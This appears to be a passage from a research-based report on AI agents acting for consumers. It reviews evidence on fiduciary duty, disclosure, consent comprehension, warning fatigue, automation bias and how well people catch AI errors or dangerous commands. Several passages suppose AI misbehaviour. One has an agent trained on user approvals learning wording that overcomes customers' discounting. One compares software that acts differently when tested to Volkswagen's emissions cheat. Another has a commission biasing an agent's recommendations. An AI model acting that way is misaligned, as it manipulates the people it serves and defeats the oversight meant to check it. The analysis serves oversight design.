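In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) compared US states where courts hold brokers to a fiduciary duty under common law with states where courts do not. Registered investment advisers owe the duty in every state, which makes them a useful comparison group. If customers in the stricter states were just wealthier or more careful, investment advisers there should also sell them better products. The researchers examined individual sales of deferred annuities, which may well include the retired woman's seven-year product.

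They found that the duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year. On $80,000, that is $200 a year, or about $1,400 over seven years. It also reduced the entry of affected firms into the market by 16%.

A fiduciary duty can affect the advice clients get in two ways. It can raise every firm's fixed costs by adding paperwork, which opponents often argue is its main effect. Some firms would then stay out of the market, and returns would improve only if those firms gave worse advice. The duty can also make bad advice itself more expensive to give, for example by exposing a firm to lawsuits, so that the firms still in business improve. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate these effects and found that both were at work. In their simulations, making the duty stricter kept improving the quality of advice. However, clients' welfare also depends on whether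 they can get advice, and someone whose local firm never opened may get none.

Egan and colleagues studied what happened after the US Department of Labor proposed in 2016 to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement savings. Sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%, and sales in general became more sensitive to what the product cost the investor. Comparing expensive annuities with cheap ones rules out explanations that would affect both equally, such as a fall in the stock market. But something else could have turned brokers against the expensive products at the same time, so the comparison between states is stronger evidence that the duty caused the improvement. Brokers and insurers had apparently changed their behaviour largely in anticipation of the rule, which a federal appeals court struck down in 2018 before all of it had taken effect.

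In both studies, clients bought better products without being taught anything, because the law changed what was profitable for firms to sell. This is encouraging for people who will never understand an annuity contract.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing conflicts of interest is easier than forbidding them, and most proposals for AI agents include disclosure. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment that cast doubt on whether disclosure works. Students guessed how much money was in jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, but advisers who had examined the jars closely gave them suggestions.

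Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 if they did. Guessers discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but by less than the advisers had raised it. As a result, disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced those of the guessers it was supposed to protect.

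The same researchers reported further experiments in 2011 that helped explain this. Some advisers exaggerated because they expected their clients to discount what they said. Others seemed to feel free to take advantage of a client who had been warned. The researchers also found a remedy for clients who discount too little, which was to show them biased and unbiased advice side by side.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people more likely to follow advice, even though they trust it less. In experiments that Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain published in 2013, people chose between two lotteries, and an adviser who would profit from the worse one recommended it. Those who learned of the conflict trusted the adviser less but were more likely to take his advice. They felt pressure to help him once they knew what he stood to gain, and rejecting his advice would have implied that they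 thought him corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

Disclosure does not always have these harmful effects. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers can avoid a conflict of interest, having to disclose it leads many of them to avoid it, and their advice improves. Sah later found that disclosure reduced bias in settings where professional norms clearly put the client first, apparently because it reminded advisers of those norms. Disclosure therefore seems to work best when advisers can still give up the commission, and worst when they cannot avoid the conflict and only the client can correct for the bias.

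### Which findings carry over to software

The results that depend on the customer's ignorance should apply to AI agents with little change. A buyer who cannot tell a needed repair from a needless one is no better able to judge when a program recommends it than when a person does, so price competition and star ratings are unlikely to ensure quality in either case. The fiduciary results should also apply fairly well if the duty falls on companies. Both studies found effects on what firms sold or whether they entered the market, and the makers of AI agents also have products, costs and lawyers. Higher fixed costs could be a greater concern for AI if they leave the market to a few very large companies.

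Findings about the experts' own feelings are less likely to transfer to AI agents. An agent has no licence or reputation among colleagues to lose. It also has no income to compare with its customer's, so it has no reason to do a needless repair out of envy. Equal margins, where a company earns the same amount whatever its agent recommends, might therefore work better for software than they did for students. In the laboratory, buyers met a mixture of honest and dishonest sellers, but millions of people may use the same agent. If it is biased towards one bank's products, all of them are exposed to that bias.

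Disclosure could either help or harm an AI agent's customers. A program can learn to exaggerate without feeling licensed to. If customers discount its recommendations after a disclosure and its maker trains it on their approvals, training will favour whatever wording overcomes the discount. But people may find it easier to turn down a program than a person whose feelings they might hurt. A second opinion from an agent with no commission would also cost very little, so comparing advice side by side would be much more practical than with human advisers. Economists have also studied separating diagnosis from treatment as a safeguard, according to a review by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer. Dulleck and colleagues cite evidence that in Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe, prescriptions respond to the doctors' profit margins. To apply this safeguard to AI, a company that earns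 nothing from the sale could provide the agent that recommends a savings product.

The biggest advantage of testing software rather than human advisers is that testers can run the same agent as often as they like. Suppose a commission makes an agent choose the sponsored product 55% of the time instead of 50%. Testers would need about 1,600 runs with the commission and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those 3,200 runs are more than ten times the number of visits in the Boston study. No undercover client could present the same adviser with the same portfolio that many times, but testers might finish the runs in an afternoon.

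Such tests can mislead if the software behaves differently when someone is checking it. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Testers also need to know the right answer. Schneider could judge garages because he knew what was wrong with the car. Anyone testing a savings agent will need invented customers whose pensions, homes and families are described in enough detail for experts to agree on what each should buy.

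## Trials of consent forms and warnings

Even when an agent is loyal, the person it serves may not understand or heed what it says. Medical researchers have tested for decades how well people understand the consent forms they sign, and browser makers have recorded how millions of people respond to warnings that interrupt them. Their results show when an agent can rely on telling someone about a risk.

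### What people understand of the forms they sign

Clinical trials offer fairly good conditions for informed consent. An ethics board usually checks the wording beforehand, and participants have an obvious reason to care what they are agreeing to. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies that questioned participants, or the parents of child participants, about their trials:

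| What researchers tested | Share who understood | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| That there were risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| That chance decided who got which treatment (randomisation) | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

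Different studies tested different items, so small gaps between the rows mean little. But some people seem to know a trial is risky without being able to name any of the risks. The retired woman with $80,000 would be in the same position if she knew that the seven-year product "has conditions" but not that leaving early costs $6,400. People also did worse on several items when they had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

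Results vary widely around these averages. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that understanding of randomisation ranged from 10% to 96%. Some of this variation must come from the tests, which differed in difficulty and took place anywhere from before people signed the consent form to five years afterwards.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In an Argentine study covered by the same review, 51% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% showed a high level when tested. So when a user answers "yes" to "Do you understand?", the agent has little evidence that they do.

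Tam and colleagues found that understanding had not improved in 30 years, despite many attempts to make consent better. They suggest trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or understanding may already be as high as it will go. They also acknowledge that their analysis may have been too weak to detect an improvement.

### What raises understanding

Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed randomised trials of 54 attempts to improve participants' understanding. They measured effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores. A value of 0.5 means that the group receiving the intervention scored, on average, half a standard deviation higher than the comparison group.

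Rewritten consent forms, usually with simpler language and a better layout, had a very large pooled effect of 1.73, but this came mostly from simulations in which people only imagined joining a trial. In real settings the effect was 0.57, with a confidence interval that just included zero. In four trials of simplified forms in real settings, average raw scores rose by only one to three percentage points.

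Shortening a form may not help much. One team rewrote a form from college level to seventh-grade level, shortened it and added pictures, but comprehension scores rose only from 56% to 58%. Nishimura and colleagues think too few trials have directly compared short and long forms to tell whether short ones work better.

Longer conversations worked more reliably. Nishimura and colleagues report a pooled effect of 0.53 in their summary and 1.03 in their results section, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. In one trial, cancer patients who received an extra phone call from a nurse scored 83%, while those who did not scored 66%. But only three of the six attempts to extend the discussion produced a significant improvement.

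Many clinicians recommend "teach-back", in which the patient explains the plan in her own words and the doctor corrects any mistakes. The closest methods in the review were three quizzes with feedback, one of which had a significant effect. Elderly volunteers who repeated that quiz up to three times, until they got everything right, scored 89% instead of 69%. Practice at the quiz may explain part of that gain. Scores were 10 and 11 points higher with the other two quizzes, but those trials had only 24 and 32 patients and could easily have missed a real effect.

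Decision aids, which set out a person's options and their likely results, often use pictures to show how common a risk is. In an online experiment with about 3,000 parents, replacing text with such pictures raised scores from 49% to 67%, but replacing it with tables did not help. An agent could also use pictures to explain an exit charge, though the result may not carry over because the parents were considering an imaginary trial.

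In one experiment, volunteers who went through a consent form with a computer character understood about as much as those who went through it with a person. The comparison included only 18 volunteers, too few to show that the two methods were equally good. Among people with adequate health literacy, both methods did better than having volunteers read the form alone. If conversation is what helps, AI agents have a large advantage over paper because they can answer questions at any hour at almost no cost.

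### Warnings that experts and laypeople dismiss

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe drugs that may interact badly. In the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 such alerts. Early studies cited in the paper found override rates between 58% and 95%, and recent ones found rates between 91% and 96%.

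These doctors could understand the alerts, so ignorance doesn't explain the overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* attributes many overrides to poor content and low specificity, meaning the software raises too many alerts about combinations that don't matter for the patient. Doctors also accept fewer alerts when inappropriate ones keep recurring. Overriding an irrelevant alert is the right decision, but repeated irrelevant alerts can cause habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal. A doctor who has correctly dismissed 50 alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it.

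Web browsers show that laypeople do heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings that users of Firefox and Chrome saw in 2013. They measured how often people clicked through to the site anyway:

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
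| The browser cannot confirm that the connection is secure | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Earlier laboratory experiments had suggested that people ignore most security warnings. In one of them, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced their behavior, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The browser records are more trustworthy because people were using their own computers and risking their own passwords.

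False alarms probably explain part of the difference between the rows. Warnings about harmful software and fake sites were almost always correct, while many connection warnings appeared only because someone had set up a website badly. A user who had clicked through several connection warnings without harm had good reason to expect no harm from clicking through the next. However, the comparison is not an experiment, and the warnings also differed in design.

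People also seem more likely to click through warnings they see often. The most common connection warning in Chrome appeared when the browser did not recognise the issuer of a site's security certificate. These made up 56% of connection warnings, and people clicked through 82% of them. Warnings about expired certificates were much rarer, and people clicked through 57% of them and took longer to decide. Akhawe and Felt call this consistent with warning fatigue. Another possible explanation is that an expired certificate surprises people because the site worked the week before.

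Either way, many users must have noticed the stated reason. Chrome put it in the main message. Firefox put it in a second window that opened only after the user had started to bypass the warning, where it made little difference to what people did. Chrome users rarely looked for details, clicking "Help me understand" on 1.6% of connection warnings, so a fact that matters to the decision has to be in the message itself.

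A warning also has to interrupt the person before she acts. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier experiment in which researchers sent fake shopping emails to 60 people. The emails fooled 90% of those whose browser showed a warning without interrupting them. The figure was 45% when the same browser interrupted people with a warning, and zero when another browser showed a more forceful one.

Giving people time to think may also help. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises a 1998 review which found that people given more information and more time to reflect tended to be less willing to join a trial. This somewhat supports a two-day wait before a large purchase, although a lower rate of consent does not prove that people decided better.

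### Why most warnings about rare harms are false

A detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if the harm is rare. Suppose 1 in 200 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a detector flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it flags 45 of the 50 harmful ones and about 498 of the 9,950 harmless ones. The user sees about 543 warnings, of which only 1 in 12 is true.

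In general, if b is the share of actions that are harmful, d the share of harmful actions the detector flags and f the share of harmless actions it flags, then

share of warnings that are true = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is small, the share of warnings that are true depends far more on the false-alarm rate f than on the detection rate d. Raising d from 90% to 100% increases that share only from 1 in 12 to 1 in 11. Lowering f from 5% to 0.5% increases it to about 1 in 2, because the detector then flags only about 50 harmless actions along with the 45 harmful ones.

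The number of warnings also falls, from 543 to 95. For someone whose agent takes 20 actions a day, that means going from about one warning a day to a little more than one a week. The same figures apply to approval prompts if the agent uses a detector to decide when to ask.

Developers who reduce false alarms usually have to let more harmful actions go unflagged, but they can still stop more of them overall if users heed more of the warnings. If users heed 30% of the frequent warnings, as Chrome users did with connection warnings, the first detector stops about 13 of the 50 harmful actions. A detector with fewer false alarms that flags only 35 of the 50 stops more than that if users heed at least 39% of its warnings. A company that judges detectors only by how many harmful actions they flag would still choose the first one.

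Google seems to have designed a newer Chrome warning, about websites that don't encrypt their connections, with this in mind. Google (2025) found in a test that the median user saw fewer than one such warning a week, and users at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. According to Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025), the browser warns people only about public sites that are new to them or that they rarely visit. Someone who uses the same unencrypted site every morning will therefore not have to dismiss the warning every day. Google planned to turn the setting on for everyone in October 2026.

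### The case against mandated disclosure

Disclosing conflicts of interest backfired in some experiments with human advisers. The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue more broadly, in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, that laws requiring businesses and professionals to give people standard information regularly fail, whether the subject is loans, surgery or software.

Much of their evidence shows that people don't read what they receive. One software company hid an offer of $1,000 in its licence agreement, and nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later. In a study of online contracts, about 1 shopper in 1,000 looked at the terms, typically for 29 seconds. The terms averaged more than 2,000 words.

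Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that clearer writing would not be enough because there are too many disclosures. They imagine Chris Consumer, who reads everything from the sticker on his toaster's cord to the terms of the websites he visits at work. The reading takes up much of his day and improves none of his decisions. Lawmakers consider each disclosure as if it were the only one, in which case it might be worth reading. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure rules can crowd out better regulation. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

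A researcher replied in The Regulatory Review that people do use simple information, such as calorie counts and fuel economy, and that disclosure can work even if customers ignore it. When US water utilities had to publish contaminant levels, large ones reduced their violations by 30% to 44%, although their customers could hardly switch to other water. A rule that makes AI companies publish their agents' error rates might work the same way, helping lay principals who never read the figures, as long as the companies disliked looking bad.

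Chrome's redesigned connection warning is more direct evidence, since it changed what users themselves did. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues replaced the technical text with a plain statement that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the risky one behind a link marked "Advanced". In an experiment on early versions of Chrome, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 31% to 58%. When Google released the design to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty cannot explain much of the improvement. The effect may have lasted because most users saw no more than one of these warnings a month.

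But better understanding was not the cause. Felt and colleagues also tested the new text in the old design, and it raised the share only from 31% to 32%. In a separate survey, they asked people what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email, and offered two answers. With the new text, 49% correctly chose "A hacker might read your email", up from 38% with the old text but no better than guessing. The researchers' main goal was to inform people, and they say they failed to achieve it.

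Both sides of the debate can therefore cite this result. The warning changed behaviour on a huge scale, as defenders of disclosure would hope, but left most people no better informed, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect. Although it took the form of a disclosure, it worked by steering people, which is closer to protecting them. On some sensitive sites, such as PayPal, Chrome goes further and doesn't let users click through a connection warning at all.

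Steering is easy to defend in a browser because leaving a suspicious page usually does little harm, but Felt and colleagues could not tell how many of the people who turned back avoided real attacks and how many gave up on harmless sites. An agent choosing a savings product has less reason to steer, because it doesn't know which choice is safe for the woman. A bright blue button for the account with free withdrawals would probably get her to pick it, even if the locked product suited her better. A company that earned a commission on the locked product could make that button blue instead.

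Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize standard disclosures that lawmakers write for everybody. An agent can read the 2,000 words and tell each customer the one or two facts that matter to her. She then doesn't have to read them herself, but she depends on the agent to choose the right facts.

### Wording the warning about her savings

For the seven-year product, the evidence favours interrupting the person once, before the agent opens the account. The message could read: "This locks up your $80,000 until the end of 2033. Taking the money out sooner could cost you $6,400. Another account pays about $800 a year less, but you can withdraw at any time. Is there anything you might need this money for before 2034?" The two choices should look equally attractive.

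The charge should be in dollars, because many people cannot work out 8% of $80,000. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a test of three questions, one of which was what 1% of 1,000 is. Among women of above-average literacy, 30% got every question wrong and 16% got them all right.

If she chooses the locked product, the agent could check her understanding by asking what she would do if the roof needed replacing in 2029. If she says she would just take the money out, the agent should explain the charge again. If she says she would pay for it from her pension, the agent learns that she understands and that the product may suit her. The check takes her perhaps a minute, which is reasonable for a seven-year commitment but not for a grocery order.

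The agent could also tell her that the transfer takes three days, that the interest is taxable and that the new bank has a different app. None of this is likely to change her decision, so it should go in a summary she can read later. The agent should warn her about the exit charge directly, since she will probably never open the summary. She is also more likely to read that warning if the agent has not asked her to confirm every grocery order that month.

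## Experiments on whether people notice an AI system's mistakes

An agent can warn its principal only about risks it has recognised. If it makes a mistake without realising, she has to notice the mistake herself, and approval prompts and receipts depend on her being able to. Psychologists began measuring how well people catch automated systems' errors, mostly in aviation, long before language models existed. More recent experiments have tested doctors, programmers and members of the public.

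### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated system didn't point it out. For example, an agent's summary might leave out the exit charge on a savings product, and the customer never asks about charges. People make an error of commission when they follow the system's instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The customer would make this error if she approved the purchase because the agent recommended it, even though the charge was visible on the screen.

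*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both kinds of error with a simple flight simulator. Eighty students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching some gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

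In an experiment described in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges contradicted them. Skitka's report to NASA on the same experiment, *Automation*, adds that only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions and almost a quarter followed all six.

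The students underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed its instructions. It announced 94% of events, but on average they thought it announced about 81%. Professional pilots showed a similar gap between belief and behaviour. In simulated flights, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

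A person can follow a wrong instruction because she never looks at the other evidence, sees it but discounts it, or looks at it without taking it in. Adding information to an approval prompt does not help someone who looks at the screen without taking it in.

Even so, the students did better with the aid, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students working alone. On the 88 events the aid handled correctly, they got 83 right, compared with 72 for students working alone. On the other 12, they got fewer than 6 right, compared with almost 12. If every event matters equally and people's behaviour doesn't change as the aid fails more often, the aid would have had to fail on about a fifth of events before students were better off without it. But events in an aeroplane don't matter equally, and one missed fire outweighs many well-timed button presses.

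Medical researchers later found automation bias in hospitals as well as laboratories. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* summarises their findings: various measures reduce the bias but none reliably removes it, and it is more likely when people are busy, the task is complex or time is short. A consumer who approves an agent's purchases from her phone between meetings often faces these conditions.

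### Doctors who consult a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

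NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups used ChatGPT's suggestions, though they didn't have to. Doctors who received unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That average includes the three cases where both groups saw the same sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

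Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

When a doctor was right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65% of the time. Chanda and colleagues point out that this figure would have been near zero if doctors had deferred indiscriminately. It varied greatly with how doctors judged the assistant's sources. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. These samples are small, and doctors already persuaded by the wrong answer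 may have read its sources more generously. Still, many agents now attach links to their recommendations, and a lay principal may be unable to tell whether a linked page supports the recommendation.

The same data give some reason to doubt that people should try to catch more mistakes. The counts imply that the assistant was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors scored 82.6% using their own judgment, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. They rightly kept their own answer in 31 cases when the assistant was wrong, but rejected a correction they needed in 61 cases.

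If that was true of dermatologists, it is probably true of many laypeople who use a good agent. Someone who knows little about savings products may get the best results by accepting whatever a loyal and competent agent recommends. But she cannot tell whether her agent is loyal and competent. If she accepts everything it recommends, it would be misleading for the company to call her approval a safeguard.

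Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring, though harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared specialists' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. It found no systematic difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment, and presents this as evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot. But the notes would also have looked alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have concluded anyway, and they don't show whether a doctor would have caught a serious error.

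### Members of the public who ask a chatbot about their health

Patients are even less able to check an answer. They have no training in interpreting symptoms or comparing diagnoses, which makes them easier to sway, according to *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on voice assistants for self-diagnosis.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which people who could use AI to answer medical questions checked facts less often and did worse. It also cites a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues of people looking for information, in which those who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when they were often wrong. Several said they found the chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". Someone without medical knowledge may have no other way to judge a medical answer, and language models easily produce answers that sound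 reasonable whether or not they are right.

Much of the research on this group relies on what people say they would do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of studies, found that people expect to follow a chatbot's advice less closely than a doctor's. Such answers may not match what people actually do, since students in the flight simulator experiment who doubted the aid followed it anyway.

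It is also difficult to separate whether people notice an error from other things that affect their answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) surveys experiments, including one by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used a language model as a medical assistant in ten clinical scenarios. The researchers scored whether people identified the condition and correctly decided what to do. The task is realistic because the model made the errors itself. But someone can get the wrong answer because she forgot to mention a symptom, not only because she missed an error. Researchers who want to measure only whether people notice errors usually plant them.

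### Work that is wrong but looks finished

A silent error is a mistake that produces no visible sign of failure. Lay principals can usually tell when an app crashes or a payment bounces, so silent errors are the kind that matters most for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted silent errors in a coding agent's work and observed whether people found them.

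Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained an obvious error, which made a built-in test fail and display a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent error, and the test passed. The instructions said that the test covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it with their own examples or question the agent.

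One task was to add up a customer's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't necessarily have revealed the mistake. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen it immediately, because the balance should have been zero.

The study recorded usable results for 71 of the silent-error tasks. Participants rarely failed because they did nothing:

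| How far participants got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more errors in other ways, for a total of 28 (39%). The biggest drop came where people checked the work but not in a way relevant to the error. In 23 tasks they did only generic checks, such as asking the agent to look over its code. In five others they had evidence of the error in front of them but didn't recognise it.

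These people could at least read the code. Someone who asks an agent to dispute a hospital bill may have no idea what the equivalent of testing with a charge and a refund would be. She can ask "Are you sure this is right?", but that is a generic check, and it relies on the system that made the mistake.

Participants had little sense of when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they did not fix the silent error, they rated their confidence in the solution as 4 or 5 out of 5. Their answers about effort were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent error but not the other said, on average, that they had checked more thoroughly in the task where they succeeded. Across all participants, people also spent longer on tasks where they succeeded, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. The time a user takes might therefore tell an agent more about whether she has really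 reviewed something than her stated confidence does.

People improved with feedback. After three tasks, including one with a silent error, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. The share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but more of them recognised the error. Some of the gain may have come from practice, and one participant reported suspecting a trap because of the results. Consumers would seldom get such feedback, because a silent error gives them no sign that anything went wrong. The woman whose agent chose a poor savings product would learn of the mistake only several years later, if at all.

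Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent error came immediately after an obvious one, participants fixed the silent error in 12 of 24 tasks. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, users of a good agent get little practice at being suspicious, since most of its tasks go well.

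### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Deciding whether to approve a single action is much easier than reviewing finished work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people do this well when using Claude Code, its coding agent. In one mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

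The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automatic check on the agent's actions blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, but about 5% of the time once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

In the earlier worked example, asking a reviewer with this catch rate was worth −$9. Asking would be worth $25 at a catch rate of 17% and −$95 at 5%, which is almost as bad as the −$100 from acting without asking. The same prompt can therefore be worth showing at the start of a session but not an hour later.

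In this experiment, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through. Using both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, so adding a person would have raised the share stopped by less than one percentage point.

These figures may not reflect how people behave with their own property, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session compares different people. It would be exaggerated if the testers who got through the most prompts were also the least careful. Still, the decline fits the habituation that researchers have seen with hospital alerts and the very high approval rates that Anthropic reports from ordinary use.

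Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in an announcement that it was making the automatic check the default. It reported the check's catch rate in the experiment but not how many harmless commands the check would have blocked, and a check that blocked every command would have a perfect catch rate. The finding about people is less open to doubt than the comparison with the software, because it doesn't depend on how well the check works. But Anthropic wanted to replace approval prompts, so it benefited from showing that they fail.

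### When expertise helps

Several medical studies suggest that expertise helps people notice an AI system's mistakes but leaves many uncaught, so lay people who hire or learn from an expert may still miss many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

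*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often than their seniors, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify independently. If so, laypeople should show the strongest automation bias, because almost every answer is hard for them to verify.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, more experienced programmers also fixed a larger share of silent errors. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant.

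*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that people with technical expertise were often worse than others at noticing that an agent had been compromised. A 2012 review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found mixed evidence on the effect of experience. According to the summary in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, people who are confident in their own decisions rely less on technology, but familiarity with a technology can dull their reactions to it and make them doubt their own instincts.

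Part of the conflict probably comes from treating knowledge of the subject and familiarity with the tool as the same kind of experience. Knowing the subject helps a person see that an answer is wrong, while being used to the tool mostly gives her reasons to trust it. The coding study measured both, and only skill in Python was associated with fixing errors; people who often gave agents long tasks did no better than people who rarely did. This distinction doesn't explain the whole conflict, because knowing how agents work is also technical knowledge, and it can presumably lead someone to check whether the agent's procedure looks right instead of whether its result is right.

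This is discouraging for lay principals, because after a year of using an agent to manage their savings, they would be more familiar with the agent but might not have learned anything about savings.

### Whether people check more carefully when it matters to them

Many of these experiments gave people tasks whose outcomes didn't affect them. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue that this may have inflated estimates of automation bias. They found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant training but gave them tasks unlike their real work. The studies in which experts did something close to their own jobs found much weaker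 evidence of the bias or none.

Comments from the programmers support this. One told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and that higher stakes would have led to more checking. The browser records in the previous section also support it, since people risking their own passwords heeded warnings more often than laboratory studies had predicted.

However, Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies that differed in many ways, and did not test the explanation directly. The online workers had neither a stake in the task nor knowledge of it, while the experts had both. The studies therefore can't show whether the experts did better because they cared or because they knew what to look for.

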